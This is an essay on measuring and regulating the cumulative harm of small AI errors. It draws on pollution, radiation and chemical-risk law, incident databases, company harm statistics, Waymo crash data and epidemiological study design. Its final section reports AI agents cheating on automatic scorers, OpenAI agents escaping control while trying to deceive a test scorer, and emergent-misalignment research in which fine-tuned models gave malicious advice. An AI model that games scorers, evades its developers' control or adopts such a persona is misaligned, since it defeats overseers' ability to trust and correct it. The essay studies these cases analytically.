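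In 2003 the EPA published a broader *Framework for Cumulative Risk Assessment*. Assessors using it start with a group of people, such as the residents of one neighbourhood, and examine what affects them, including noise, poverty and poor access to health care as well as chemicals. This is closer to how people live and to what Šucha proposes for AI, but it is much harder to do because there is no natural way to convert traffic noise into an equivalent dose of insecticide. The framework was guidance and didn't require the agency to regulate anything. The pesticide law covered fewer risks but required the EPA to consider them when it set legal limits.

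### Contributions too small to regulate

Regulators often exempt small contributors because inspecting each one seems to cost more than it is worth. In *Regulatory Intervention*, a chapter of *Regulating a Thousand Cuts*, Nelson (2025) explains how these exemptions can defeat a rule. For example, an EU directive requires an environmental assessment for poultry farms with more than 60,000 places for hens. Ten new farms with 59,000 places each would bring 590,000 hens to one valley without automatically needing an assessment. Officials can still require one, because under the directive they must consider combined effects when they screen smaller projects.

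Nelson distinguishes gaps that lawmakers create on purpose, by exempting someone, from gaps they leave by never mentioning an activity. Poor enforcement can create a third kind, even when the rule covers everyone. A regulator might close the first kind by repealing an exemption, but that would not fix poor enforcement.

Full regulation of every small contributor would be expensive and often unfair. Nelson collects cheaper alternatives from around the world:

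- In Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, someone who wants to install a boat mooring, which damages seagrass, needs a permit and may have to pay into a fund for repairs.
- In British Columbia, agreements with tribes reserve them a share of the total allowable catch, so their fishing counts towards the overall limit.
- Adelaide subsidises better windows for people who live beside noisy roads, without regulating each car.
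- Seychelles began its plan to restore shark populations by registering small-scale shark fishers, so that it could decide later whether to restrict them.

An AI regulator could use the last of these almost unchanged. Suppose it exempts any tool that makes fewer than 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and 5,000 exempt tools make 400 each, or 2 million in total. A small agency could not inspect all 5,000, but it would cost little to have each vendor register and report how many decisions its tool makes. The agency would then know whether the exempt tools added up to a large total.

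Nelson's distinction between two kinds of limit may matter even more for AI. Requiring every factory to fit a certain filter doesn't stop total pollution from rising as more factories open, whereas a limit on pollution in the surrounding air forces each factory to emit less as their number grows. A limit on AI error rates is like the filter requirement. In the earlier example of 12 million harmful answers a year, if developers halved the error rate while use tripled, the total would rise to 18 million, even though every developer could truthfully report that its product was twice as safe.

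Limits on totals are harder to enforce because someone has to measure the total and decide who must cut back, and each contributor can say its own share is too small to matter. Nelson also points out that we learn little from a total unless we know what it affects, since withdrawing the same amount of water could be trivial for a large river and ruinous for a small stream.

### Radiation limits and the linear model

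The Trump administration has challenged several long-standing defaults since 2025. In May 2025 it issued Executive Order 14300, which criticised the linear no-threshold model and a rule based on it, that nuclear companies must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* says the order told the NRC to adopt fixed limits in their place, but the wording quoted by the NRC only required the agency to reconsider the model and "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits".

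The NRC reconsidered the linear model and kept it. In its July 2026 proposal, the agency says that no alternative has enough scientific support and that the evidence doesn't justify a fixed safe limit for cancer. It cites a 2020 analysis suggesting that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. The present limit for workers is 5 rem a year, so even if a threshold exists, that wouldn't show that this limit is harmless.

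The NRC proposes to drop ALARA, the principle that radiation exposure should be kept "as low as reasonably achievable". It says companies and inspectors had come to treat this as "as low as possible", with no clear point at which to stop reducing exposure. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the principle to an additional rule on top of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit.

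Zhang (2026) explains in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that, under the new system, companies would have to train workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those expected to receive more than 0.5 rem. Below 5 rem, they could reject further protection that cost too much, with $5,200 per *person-rem* as an example of a reasonable price. A person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten. At that price, a company could refuse to pay more than $10,400 for a shield that spared 20 workers 0.1 rem each, or 2 person-rem in total.

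A price of $5,200 per person-rem is a linear rule, since it counts very small doses in full. The NRC expects its proposed changes to save industry about $9.5 million a year. At that price, a rise of about 1,800 person-rem a year in total exposure would cancel the saving. Exposure might not rise that much, because companies may keep their current practices. Finding out would require monitoring, and the proposal reduces some reporting.

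The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the agency of bending to political pressure even though it confirmed the science behind the old rules. Before the proposal, the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, had complained that ALARA led companies to minimise doses without weighing the costs. Both objections are mainly about risk management. The two organisations disagree about how much a company should spend to remove a small risk, and a better dose-response curve wouldn't settle that.

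The rule isn't final. Public comments closed on 31 August 2026, and as of 1 September the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 17 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Under the executive order, final rules were due within 18 months of 23 May 2025, according to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, so the planned date is almost three months late.

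### Chemical assessments and the value of cleaner air

Since 1985 the EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) has carried out the first two Red Book steps for individual chemicals, and other EPA offices and state governments have used its results to set their own limits. On 27 April 2026, the agency's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, told EPA offices to review how they had relied on IRIS. *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* (Targ, Leopold and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note for industry, reports that each office will now decide matters such as the dose-response curve for itself.

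In a memo, Fotouhi criticises IRIS for compounding cautious assumptions. The complaint has some merit. An assessor might divide a dose that is safe for rats by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, by 10 again in case some people are more sensitive than others, and by 10 again for missing data. The resulting limit is a thousandth of the rat dose. If each factor is three times larger than it needs to be, the limit is 27 times too strict. Fotouhi also writes that some IRIS values are far below naturally occurring levels.

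Giving assessments to the offices that write the rules makes consistent defaults harder to maintain, though it doesn't in itself contradict the Red Book, which rejected a separate body for assessments. The air office and the water office could now assume different dose-response curves for the same chemical, much like the confusion that led to the Red Book. Targ and colleagues expect a new office under the EPA's administrator to coordinate the offices. They also note that the memo creates no replacement for the IRIS values.

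Environmental scientists told ProPublica that the change could reopen old decisions, including how much arsenic the EPA allows in drinking water. But in late August 2026, the EPA's *Integrated Risk Information System* (IRIS) website still offered the programme's assessments, under a notice that the values are "not necessarily intended for use as regulatory levels". California has begun to assess more chemicals itself. E&E News' *Calif. steps up chemical reviews amid EPA program demise* reports that the state's draft cancer estimate for ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, is very close to the one IRIS adopted in 2016.

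The EPA has also stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which are specks of soot and other pollution small enough to get deep into the lungs. It made this change in a rule on gas turbines on 12 January 2026, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency argued that earlier estimates gave a "false sense of precision". It said it would resume the estimates once its models met rigorous standards, and that leaving out a dollar figure didn't mean ignoring people's health, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026).

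Suppose a rule costs companies $200 million a year and would prevent between 10 and 100 deaths. If officials value each death prevented at $10 million, the benefit is between $100 million and $1 billion, and the rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than 20 deaths. An analyst who is unsure of the number can publish the whole range. Leaving the deaths out treats the benefit of preventing them as exactly zero, which is more precise than the range and almost certainly wrong.

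The omission matters because, as W. Kip Viscusi told Newsday, the targeted air rules account for a "dominant share" of the lives saved by recent EPA regulation. Viscusi helped develop the government's method for valuing health risks. The omission's legal effect may be smaller, since the law doesn't require a cost-benefit analysis for setting air quality rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*.

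AI regulators could easily make the same omission. They can calculate to the dollar what a safeguard costs a company, but the harm it prevents may be spread over millions of people and known only to within a factor of ten.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that AI policy should learn from pollution control because some AI harms build up from many small doses. Its example is a hiring system that consistently ranks certain candidates slightly lower, which can do as much damage as an open rejection but is much harder to see. The essay acknowledges where the comparison fails, and some of those failures are serious.

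People benefit directly from using AI. Breathing lead never made anyone healthier, so less was always better for the person breathing it. Someone who asks a chatbot for medical advice may be better off with some use than with none, but worse off if they rely on it for everything. Harm would then fall at first and rise later as use increases, so cutting everyone's use could do harm. Medical X-rays are a closer comparison, because a doctor is supposed to judge whether a scan will do the patient more good than harm, and then use no more radiation than the scan needs.

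The comparison with lead fits better when people didn't choose the AI system. A benefits claimant has no more say over the office's software than a child in 1970 had over exhaust from leaded gasoline, and the office keeps most of the savings from using it. Regulators have a stronger case for limiting exposure that people didn't choose than for limiting what adults choose to use.

AI systems also change much faster than chemicals. Lead was the same substance in 1925 and 1975, so a good study of it stayed useful for decades. A company may replace a chatbot one year into a five-year study of it, and even a minor update can change how safe a model is. Pollution control offers a partial solution by measuring what happens to people as well as what comes out of the source. Blood tests captured lead from petrol, cans and paint together. Similarly, a benefits office can compare wrong refusals per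 1,000 claims before and after it changes its model, though finding out how many of them the model caused takes further work.

Free speech law is an obstacle that the EPA never faced with petrol. A limit on how often chatbots may discuss politics, or on how persuasive they may be, would restrict what people can say and hear. How far the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output is contested. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Courts can block even reporting duties, as a federal appeals court did in 2024 with part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A rule that a benefits office must recheck its refusals is much safer from a free-speech challenge, because it governs a decision about someone's money.

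Regulators would also need legal authority to act on accumulated risk. The EPA could restrict lead in fuel because its statute covered fuels that endanger public health, even if no one could identify a particular child harmed by them. The state laws on frontier AI define catastrophic risk by single incidents and don't give regulators similar power over small errors. Even with good evidence of accumulated harm, regulators might therefore be unable to act until a legislature changed the law.

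Pesticide law's idea of a common mechanism needs some adjustment for AI, because a wrong refusal and a bad medical answer can't be measured in a common unit. The idea works better for tools built on the same underlying model, which may share faults. If 50 such tools from different vendors misread the same kind of form, a regulator could review them as one source of harm, even if each was too small to require review on its own.

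The distinction between measuring a risk and accepting it applies to AI almost unchanged. Suppose a company tests a hiring tool, finds that it wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants, and announces that the tool is "safe". Outsiders can check the 2% measurement, but calling the tool "safe" is a decision that 2% is acceptable, which the company has made on behalf of people who had no part in it. A regulator could require the company to publish the measurement and the decision separately, with the reasons for the decision.

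Companies' control over evidence is as much a problem with AI as it was with lead. According to the essay, DuPont toxicologists found around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" of its title, seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. AI companies likewise hold most of the records of how people use their products and what goes wrong. They may publish more than DuPont did, but nobody outside the companies can tell what they have left out.

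A default like the extra safety margin for children would give vendors a reason to share what they know. Suppose tools for processing benefits wrongly refuse between 1% and 4% of claims. If a new vendor offers no data, the regulator could assume 4% until the vendor proves otherwise. An office with 50,000 claims a year would then have to plan for 2,000 wrong refusals and pay for enough caseworkers to find them. A vendor that showed a rate of 1% would cut that number to 500, which would give the office a good reason to buy its tool.

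## Whether the total harm of small AI errors can be measured

Regulators can measure small AI errors fairly well when each error leaves a record that somebody can check later, such as a refused benefit claim. Harm is much harder to measure when it is a slight change in how people think or feel, because nobody reports such a change and it can have many other causes. Most public evidence on AI harm comes from incident databases, which include little of either kind of harm.

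### What incident databases leave out

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best-known databases of AI incidents. When the paper was written, the AI Incident Database, a public archive that anyone can submit reports to, held 1,460 incidents. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to an incident.

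The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on the press. 123 named contributors sent the AI Incident Database 84% of its submissions, and most of these contributors sent in articles they happened to read. The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically and uses a language model to pick out the incidents. It processes stories in four-day windows, so it may count a follow-up article a month later as a new incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, an online tracker, sorts 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database by cause and severity, so it has the same gaps as the database.

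A harm has to get through six stages to reach such a database. Somebody has to detect it, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The report then has to reach the database and fit its definition of an incident. If 90% of dramatic accidents get through each stage, 53% end up in the database. If 50% of diffuse errors do, only 1.6% end up there. (These percentages are invented, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that the losses do multiply in this way.)

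Diffuse errors often fail at the first two stages. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow-building harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, adds that databases based on press reports over-represent large, English-speaking companies. If a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press, the pattern may never appear in these databases.

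The databases also don't record how often people use each system. Suppose one chatbot has 200 recorded incidents in 10 billion conversations and another has 20 in 100 million. The second chatbot's incident rate is ten times the first's, but the databases would show only that it had fewer incidents.

Trends are also hard to measure because press coverage changes. If actual incidents rise from 100,000 to 120,000 while the share recorded in the database rises from 1% to 2%, recorded incidents go from 1,000 to 2,400, so a 20% increase looks like 140%. Coverage can also fall as AI becomes routine and its failures are no longer newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, suggests that this fall in coverage is probably much the stronger effect.

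The databases still show how particular failures happened, and they usually set a minimum for the total. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* tells readers to treat its contents as "public incidents", which is a fair description. But the databases are a poor basis for deciding how many inspectors should work on diffuse errors.

### Rates, exposure and what would have happened anyway

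The alternative is to estimate a rate and multiply. The earlier formula for aggregate harm, N × p × h, already does most of this, with N as the *exposure*, here the number of occasions on which harm could occur. What it lacks is a comparison with life without the AI system:

Net harm = N × (p₁h₁ − p₀h₀)

The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. For example, a benefits office might decide 200,000 claims a year using an AI tool that wrongly refuses 3% of them. If each wrong refusal causes an average loss of $1,000, the total is $6 million a year. If caseworkers wrongly refused 2% before the office had the tool, with the same average loss, the tool adds $2 million of harm a year. If they wrongly refused 4%, it prevents $2 million. An incident database could contain the same entries in both cases.

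Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on a much harder problem, estimating how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users who seek support. Nobody publishes that number, so they estimated it from partial sources: ChatGPT's number of weekly users, its share of web traffic, the share of its users who live in the United States, and OpenAI's figures on how often users show signs of suicidal intent and how its models respond.

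| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, after removing duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The first and last rows measure different things, since the monitor's cases involved actual deaths or injuries and most of the conversations presumably didn't. The number of undesired responses rose by about two-thirds because use tripled, even though the share of conversations that contained one nearly halved. After allowing for uncertainty in their inputs, the researchers put a 59% probability on chatbots having become safer per conversation while the total still grew. They put 10% on chatbots having become more harmful per conversation, and 32% on the data being insufficient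 to settle it.

The totals are less reliable than the trend. The shares of undesired responses come from conversations that OpenAI chose because they were difficult, and OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that error rates on its tests don't represent ordinary use. If the true shares were a tenth as high in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the trend would be the same because a constant bias cancels out when the years are compared.

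The estimate also leaves out p₀h₀. Some of these people would otherwise have called a crisis line, and some would have told nobody. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis must subtract the harm that AI prevents, but they had no data to do this.

They sometimes recommend giving no estimate, for instance when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They tried to classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not, partly because failed attacks go unreported and nobody knows how many people the attackers targeted.

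### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

The two companies can see what outsiders have to guess. Both have published rates with a clear denominator, although the denominators differ.

| What the company looked for | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a week |
| OpenAI: explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
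| OpenAI: possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| Anthropic: severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Anthropic: signs that a user's view of reality had become distorted | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Anthropic: signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | Conversations |

*Who's in Charge?* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people a week. The three OpenAI groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

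The yearly share of users who show signs of suicidal intent also can't be calculated from the weekly rate of 0.15% alone. It is still 0.15% if the same people show signs every week, but about 7.5%, or 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52, if each week's group is a new random selection of users. In a fixed population of 800 million users, those shares are 1.2 million and 60 million people. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing how many people it flags in more than one week.

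Rare conditions are also hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are in crisis, and a detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It flags about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake, so the uncorrected count would be nearly twice the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and calls its figures best estimates that may change substantially.

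OpenAI's figures don't show how many people ChatGPT made worse. The rate could rise because the chatbot harms people, because more people in distress turn to it, or because users become more willing to confide in it. OpenAI makes one comparison that is closer to cause and effect. It estimates that a model update cut responses that fell short of its self-harm standards by 65%. But this measures what the model wrote, and OpenAI didn't report what happened to the users afterwards.

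The Anthropic study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. The study separates potential harm from harm that seems to have happened. A chatbot creates potential harm when it tells someone that a government plot against them is real. If the person then files documents or ends a relationship because they believe in the plot, the researchers count the distortion as *actualised*. The last row of the table includes people who sent a message Claude had drafted and later told Claude they regretted it.

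The researchers think their rates for actualised harm are probably too low, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't return to the same conversation to say so. This is likely but not certain, because at a rate of 0.018%, even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations would outnumber the real cases. The study's confidence interval, 0.016% to 0.021%, accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled, and the researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

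The researchers also had no comparison group. Someone who asks a friend instead of an AI whether their partner is a narcissist may get an equally confident and bad answer. In ratings from late 2024 to late 2025, conversations with disempowering potential became more common, but the researchers couldn't tell whether newer models, different users or greater openness caused the rise.

Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential, and to conversations in which their view of reality seemed to have become distorted. A regulator who waited for complaints would miss most of these users, and a company that trained its models on approval alone could make the problem worse.

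### What Waymo's mileage makes possible

Driverless cars are the best-measured AI systems in everyday use. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several American cities. They were in about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Human drivers would have had an estimated 1,023 over the same distance, or 3.77 per million miles, so Waymo had 82% fewer.

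This example supplies nearly every term in the net harm formula. Miles driven give the exposure, crash reports give the crash rate with AI, and police records give the rate without it. But the human baseline took considerable work. Waymo's analysts left out freeways, where its cars didn't operate without a driver for most of the period, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raised the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

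The comparison also depends on which city's human drivers are used as the baseline. Human drivers had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The rate for Waymo's San Francisco cars was 90% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, but only 66% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix.

Because Waymo publishes its mileage, other people can check the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, did so with earlier data. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81% for injury crashes, very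 close to Waymo's own figure.

The same study found 50 crashes serious enough to report involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox, two of Waymo's rivals. The researchers couldn't tell whether either number was high, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo had volunteered enough mileage data.

Few AI systems are this easy to measure. A crash is obvious and has a time and place, whereas the harm from a chatbot's bad advice may only show up months later in a doctor's surgery. Tools for assessing benefits claims are somewhere in between. Errors can be counted per claim and compared with caseworkers' past decisions, but somebody has to recheck a sample because a wrong refusal looks just like a right one.

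### Exposure that people don't choose

Researchers usually turn to epidemiology when harm takes months to appear and has many causes. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from research on air pollution. *Personal exposure* comes from AI that someone chooses to use, such as a chatbot they ask about a rash. *Ambient exposure* comes from AI that affects them whether or not they use it, such as software that decides how long they wait in an emergency department.

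People who have never used a chatbot can still have plenty of exposure to AI, which makes comparison groups hard to find. If a study compares chatbot users with non-users, but an insurer's AI system handles both groups' claims, the study can't detect any harm that system does to both groups equally.

Company data covers only users, which Parikh and colleagues compare to studying the effects of smoking using only people who buy cigarettes. Surveys can also include people who don't use AI, and one they cite found that 57% of American adults use generative AI for at least one personal purpose. But no nationally representative American survey connects AI use to later health.

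To show what such research would involve, they outline a study of chatbots and depression:

- **Participants:** teenagers aged 13 to 17 who have never had a diagnosis of depression.
- **Exposure:** chatbot use over 12 months, from the teenagers' own reports and from app logs on their phones.
- **Outcome:** a new episode of depression, shown by a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire.
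- **Adjustments:** earlier mental health, family income and education, social media use, and friendships.

Starting with teenagers who aren't depressed helps to establish whether the chatbot use or the depression came first, but a teenager who is becoming depressed may start confiding in a chatbot before anyone diagnoses the depression. Chatbot use may also replace sleep or time with friends, and the company may change the chatbot halfway through the year.

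There is also no settled way to measure people's exposure to AI. Hours of use wouldn't distinguish a teenager who practises French from one who asks for advice about self-harm. Šucha proposes recording how often people use AI systems, for how long, at what age, how many different systems they use, and how strongly the systems shape what they see. Parikh and colleagues would add the purpose of use and how far people depend on it.

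They also say the comparison with pollution is limited because AI, unlike polluted air, can improve health as well as damage it, so its dose-response curve may change direction. They worry that describing AI as a contaminant could make ordinary use look like an illness. Chatbots also adapt to each user, so two teenagers who use the same product for an hour a day may have very different exposures. A study that averaged their results could find no effect even if the chatbot had helped one and harmed the other.

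### How a 1% effect disappears

Even a well-designed study may be too small. Epidemiologists describe the strength of an effect by the *relative risk* (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If p is now the share of the population with the exposure, the share of all cases that the exposure causes, called the *attributable fraction*, is:

p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]

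Suppose half of a country's 200 million adults use a chatbot, that 1% of non-users develop some illness each year, and that using the chatbot raises this risk by 2%, to 1.02%. The relative risk is 1.02, and the formula gives 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 1%. Non-users have 1 million cases a year and users have 1.02 million, so the chatbot causes 20,000 cases a year.

A study of a million users and a million non-users would expect 10,200 cases in the first group and 10,000 in the second. Chance alone typically moves the gap between them by about 140, so a gap of 200 would be weak evidence. By the usual convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. That requires an expected gap about 2.8 times as large as the typical chance variation. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

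n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₀(1 − r₀)] ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₁ and r₀ are the two groups' risks, and 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. With risks of 1.02% and 1%, n is about 3.9 million. Larger effects need far fewer people:

| Relative risk | Share of all cases due to the chatbot | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 2,300 |
| 1.2 | 9% | 43,000 |
| 1.02 | 1% | 3.9 million |

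Depression is easier to study because it is more common. If 10% of teenagers in the study that Parikh and colleagues outline became depressed in a year, and heavy chatbot use raised this to 12%, about 3,800 teenagers in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

A larger sample reduces the role of chance but doesn't make users and non-users alike. Suppose 12% of users are lonely but only 10% of non-users are, and loneliness doubles the risk of the illness. Users would then have a 1.8% higher risk even if the chatbot did nothing, which is almost the whole effect the study was designed to detect. Researchers can adjust for loneliness if they measure it well, but when the effect is this small, any small difference they overlook could produce the result.

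Random assignment deals with this problem, and AI companies are unusually well placed to use it. Two groups of 4 million people would together make up 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI could give one group a safer version of the model first and compare the two groups before everyone else received it. It would still need to find out who became ill, which it mostly couldn't do from conversation logs, and it would need people's consent before linking their ChatGPT use to their health records.

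### Effects that an ordinary trial can find

Some effects are large enough to detect in ordinary classes. Suppose a university gives an AI tutor to a random half of the sections of each course, and final grades in those sections are 0.4 standard deviations lower. If grades are normally distributed, that would move the median student to about the 34th percentile.

No incident database would contain this harm. A student who gets a slightly lower grade can't know what they would have got without the tutor, and may well have found it helpful. Researchers can detect the effect only by comparing whole groups of students.

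Such a trial would be feasible because detecting a large effect requires few students. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations requires about 100 students in each group if researchers assign students individually, and more if they assign whole classes. An effect a tenth as large would require about 10,000 in each group.

The result wouldn't apply to AI tutors in general. Students might learn more from a tutor when a teacher leads its use, or in schools where they would otherwise get little help. A regulator who wanted to measure the total effect of AI tutors would need trials in several kinds of school, with the results weighted by how many students use tutors in each kind.

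### What companies would have to supply

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and the businesses using their systems can collect full data on failures, while public databases have only what someone has published or volunteered. To estimate total harm, a regulator would need at least the following from them:

- **Counts of use.** These should cover users, conversations and automated decisions, broken down by purpose. A total for all of ChatGPT would hide the difference between relationship advice and software development, and *Who's in Charge?* found disempowering potential in about 8% of conversations about the first and under 1% of those about the second.
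- **Errors in a random sample.** Rarer errors need larger samples. The 100,000 answers that were enough to check a 0.1% error rate would have to become about 560,000 at a rate of 0.018%.
- **The detector's own mistakes.** Without the rates of false alarms and missed cases, nobody outside can correct a company's count.
- **Dates of model changes.** If a company updates a tool in March and wrong refusals rise in April, the date gives investigators somewhere to start. Records of which users received the update first would be better still.
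- **Outcomes and earlier results.** A benefits office should keep its caseworkers' error rate from before it bought the tool, since it can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

Existing law requires little of this. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, but doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Serious incident reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require data-sharing and independent audits, and to set up registries of AI exposure similar to the networks that track side effects of medicines.

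A company could publish most of these data, including counts of use, error rates and update dates, without identifying anyone or releasing any conversations. Checking its error rates is more sensitive because someone outside the company has to read a sample of conversations, but an auditor could do that on the company's premises. If the company's detector had found 100 harmful answers in a sample and the auditor found 160 in the same sample, the regulator would know to raise the company's published rate by about 60%.

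## Whether the same safeguards work against both

An agency would less often have to choose between preventing catastrophes and preventing everyday errors if one safeguard reduced both. A safeguard is more likely to do so if small failures and disasters have the same causes. Safety engineers have argued since the 1930s about whether they do.

### Heinrich's triangle and the Texas City explosion

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich thought accidents at every level had the same causes, mostly unsafe acts by workers, so a factory that prevented the small ones would also prevent the large ones.

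His figures can't support that much. Nobody has been able to check the records behind them, and he counted any injury reported to an insurer as major, so few of his major injuries can have been disasters. He also compared accidents of the same kind. Someone who slips on an oily floor 330 times might break a leg once, but those slips wouldn't cause a factory explosion.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of *process safety*, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions.

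A safeguard can easily reduce the number of small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year from falls and cuts, and also overfills a tower four times a year, with a 1-in-500 chance of an explosion each time. Better boots and handrails halve the injuries. The number of small failures drops from 104 to 54, but the yearly chance of an explosion stays at about 0.8%.

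Small failures can still give warning if someone counts the right ones. The US Chemical Safety Board found that liquid had also risen abnormally high in most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years. Those start-ups injured nobody, so they did not affect the injury rate.

An AI tool that misreads a benefits form is probably more like a worker who slips, while an agent that cheats on a task may be more like an overfilled tower, because escaping a developer's control also involves breaking rules to reach a goal. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test. The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* treats the escape as an extreme case of the cheating that users complain about every day.

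The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 of these complaints, which a language model sorted by severity. For each of the 121 severe reports, there were about 5 significant, 11 minor and 12 negligible ones. This triangle is much narrower than Heinrich's, probably because people rarely report harmless failures. Nobody has verified the reports, and even accurate totals couldn't show whether the severe and minor failures had the same causes.

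### What happens after training on small faults

Researchers can look for shared causes more directly in AI than investigators can in a refinery, because they can train a model to misbehave in one narrow way and see what else changes.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the rate at about 20% of responses for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

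*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports a similar result from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked how to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtle mistakes in the training data led to slightly more misconduct than obvious ones.

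The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Training it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate villains, since they are likely to give bad advice, and it takes on the rest of their behaviour too. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside the model that matched such a character. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misbehaving models behave better.

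The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about intent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley's team presented nearly the same insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misconduct disappeared. Ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a form, don't usually imply bad intent either, so most of them may be unrelated to dangerous behaviour.

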